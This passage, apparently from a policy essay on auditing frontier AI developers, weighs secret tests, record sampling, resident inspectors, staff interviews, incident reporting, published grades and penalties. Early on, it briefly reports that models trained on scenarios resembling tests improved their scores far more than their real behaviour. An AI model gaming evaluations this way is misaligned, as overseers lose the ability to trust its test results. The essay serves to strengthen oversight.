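| $8 million | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Secret tests are much better when the fine is high, but worse than useless when it is low. The mixed approach in the last column gives some protection against getting the fine wrong. An auditor could announce that it will always check the few safeguards whose failure would be most dangerous, and choose the rest at random. If the fine were $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, this developer would gain nothing by meeting even the announced requirements.

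Real developers also care about their reputations, and some would meet many of the requirements without a fine. Even so, the model supports publishing the standard but not the tests, provided failing a test carries a large enough penalty.

AI auditors have a further reason to keep their tests secret, which is that developers can train models on them. When Anthropic trained models on scenarios resembling its own tests, the models' test scores improved far more than their behaviour elsewhere. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that auditors should also avoid telling the model what a test is measuring.

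Test questions are hard to keep secret. A developer that runs the test on its own computers can record the questions, so the auditor needs either new ones each time or hardware that hides them. Outsiders also can't tell whether a secret test is any good, which is one of the criticisms of the US government's classified test. Auditors could publish tests once they stop using them, as exam boards publish past papers, but they would have to withhold any that could help someone build a weapon.

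### How many records should an auditor check?

Suppose that 5% of a developer's safety-test records are faulty and an auditor checks 30 at random. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the auditor has about a 79% chance of finding at least one faulty record. Checking 60 records raises that chance to about 95%.

| Share of records that are faulty | 30 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
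|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 26% |

Sampling therefore cannot replace individual checks on the most dangerous systems. The figures also hold only if the auditor recognises every fault. If it notices only half of them, 60 checks are about as good as 30 that catch every fault.

The calculation fails if the developer chooses the records. If it has 1,000 records and hands over 200 sound ones, the auditor could read all 200 and find nothing. The developer could also leave a few records off the list, which is subtler and also works well. If 50 of the 1,000 are faulty and the developer omits 40 of those, about 1% of the remaining 960 are faulty, and 60 random checks have slightly less than an even chance of finding one. Northgate's staff did something similar when they looked for weak pupils whose books weren't too bad.

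The auditor therefore needs to draw the sample itself, from a list it has reason to think is complete. It could check the list against records the company keeps for other purposes, such as bills for computing power. The company would need to explain any large training run that appears in the bills but not on the list. This takes more work than sampling from a spreadsheet, and companies will object to handing over commercial records that seem unrelated to safety.

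### Short notice or permanent inspectors?

Short notice limits how much schools can stage for inspectors, but it also puts staff under pressure, and some schools have tried to get round it with website alerts. AI auditors can avoid some of these problems by sampling logs from past dates, but they would still need to arrive unannounced to check physical security. They could avoid revealing what interests them by copying a whole set of documents at the start instead of opening files one by one on the company's computers.

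Permanent inspectors would make advance notice of inspections irrelevant. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing federal examiners at the leading developers, as the United States already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. Their job would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions.

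Similarly, the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside AI companies. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced an outline of the bill on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the testing would take place before a company released a model or used it internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm or be stolen before any customer sees it.

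*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls truly independent monitors inside companies one of the "most promising suggestions". But Senator Schiff's own MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organisations rather than government testing.

A school can send its most disruptive pupils away for a week when inspectors visit, but a developer could hardly hide its riskiest project from inspectors who work in its building all year. However, those inspectors may come to see the company's problems as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An inspector might also hope for a job at the developer at several times the pay.

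Regular rotation would help, but Gujarat's three-year limit shows that it isn't enough on its own. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people can move between auditing and the industry, in either direction. A regulator could also occasionally send a visiting team to repeat some of the resident inspectors' work. Nobody has tested resident inspectors at an AI developer, so the case for them rests on evidence from other industries and on what short visits miss.

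### What can staff and incident records add?

Employees exposed some of the worst gaming in schools. Someone leaked the Atam Academy message about hiding exercise books, and whistleblowers contradicted the official account of Holland Park. AI auditors should therefore choose staff at random and interview them privately, as Ofsted does.

If three people in a safety team of 100 know that managers suppressed a test result, an auditor who interviews 30 at random has about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of them. That person must also be willing to talk. Interviewing many people makes this more likely, because managers can't easily tell who said what. Staff also need legal protection for speaking to the auditor, which the Illinois Act doesn't explicitly give them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would at least give auditors a right of access to personnel.

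Thirty interviews would take time from the people who do the safety work, and some staff may have a grudge. Ofsted's rule on complaints is a reasonable compromise, since a complaint can influence where inspectors look but can't decide a grade. An AI auditor could check an accusation against the logs before relying on it.

Incident records are useful for the same reason, but only if companies gain nothing by leaving things out. Under the July text, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over one. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. These reports would be confidential, which should make companies more willing to write them, but the public would see only anonymous totals.

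A rating that marked companies down for each incident would discourage them from reporting. It would be safer to grade how quickly and fully a company reports incidents, and how well it fixes their causes. The auditor would then search a random sample of logs for unreported incidents, and treat concealment as more serious than most incidents. This should stop a careful company from looking worse than one that never checks, but a developer could still fail to log an incident.

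### What should a published grade contain?

If a regulator publishes grades, the evidence from England favours several separate ones over a single average, even though separate judgements are hard to make. Each grade should also show how far a reader can rely on it. An entry might look like this invented example:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Area | Protecting models from theft |
| Grade | Needs attention |
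| Assurance level | AAL-1: the auditor took most company statements on trust |
| Evidence | One data centre and 60 randomly chosen access records, but not the two newest sites |
| Date | Evidence collected up to 1 March |
| Expiry | 1 September, or earlier if the company moves its models to a new site |
| Company's reply | Disputes one finding and will fix the others by 1 May |

The assurance level makes it harder for a company to present a three-week review as a thorough investigation. Many readers will still remember only the grade, so the grade and the assurance level should always appear together, including in the company's advertising.

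An expiry date stops a developer from promoting a new model with an old model's result. A related rule in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give a verification organisation seven days to report that one of its earlier favourable findings was no longer valid.

Short-lived grades cost more because they need frequent audits. They also give developers a reason to describe a large change as a small one. The bill would have the Commerce Department define a "substantial modification", and auditors would have to check that companies apply the definition honestly.

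A right of reply lets a company correct mistakes, but the company can also use it to wear the auditor down. The July text handles this fairly well. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will act on the recommendations, and the verification organisation would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. The government would already have the original report. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could ask for a review if they thought it had removed too much. Alternatively, a regulator could publish the report, as Ofsted does, so that the company didn't control the summary.

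### What should happen after a bad grade?

A large penalty at a single boundary gives organisations near it a strong reason to cheat. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Head teachers in England also had far more to lose from a failed inspection than from a smaller drop in grade.

If consequences rise in small steps, a developer gains less by narrowly passing. A developer with a weak grade might first get a deadline to fix the problem and a guaranteed return visit. This seems to have been enough to make many narrowly failing English schools improve. A developer that didn't act could face more frequent audits at its own expense, then fines, then limits on how it may use the model.

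The fines would need to grow with delay. The July text allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost a company $365 million. That would be more than a fifth of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the text's top category.

Gradual penalties are too slow if a model may be about to cause a disaster. The July text would therefore let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could restrict only some uses of the model, and it would have to include the conditions for ending the restriction. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft would also require an imminent risk before the government could block a model.

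This leaves a gap between fines and emergency orders. A rich developer with a serious but not yet imminent problem could pay the fines and carry on. The SAFE AI Act draft would narrow that gap by letting the commerce secretary block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues write that its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, by which time a developer could have released several new models.
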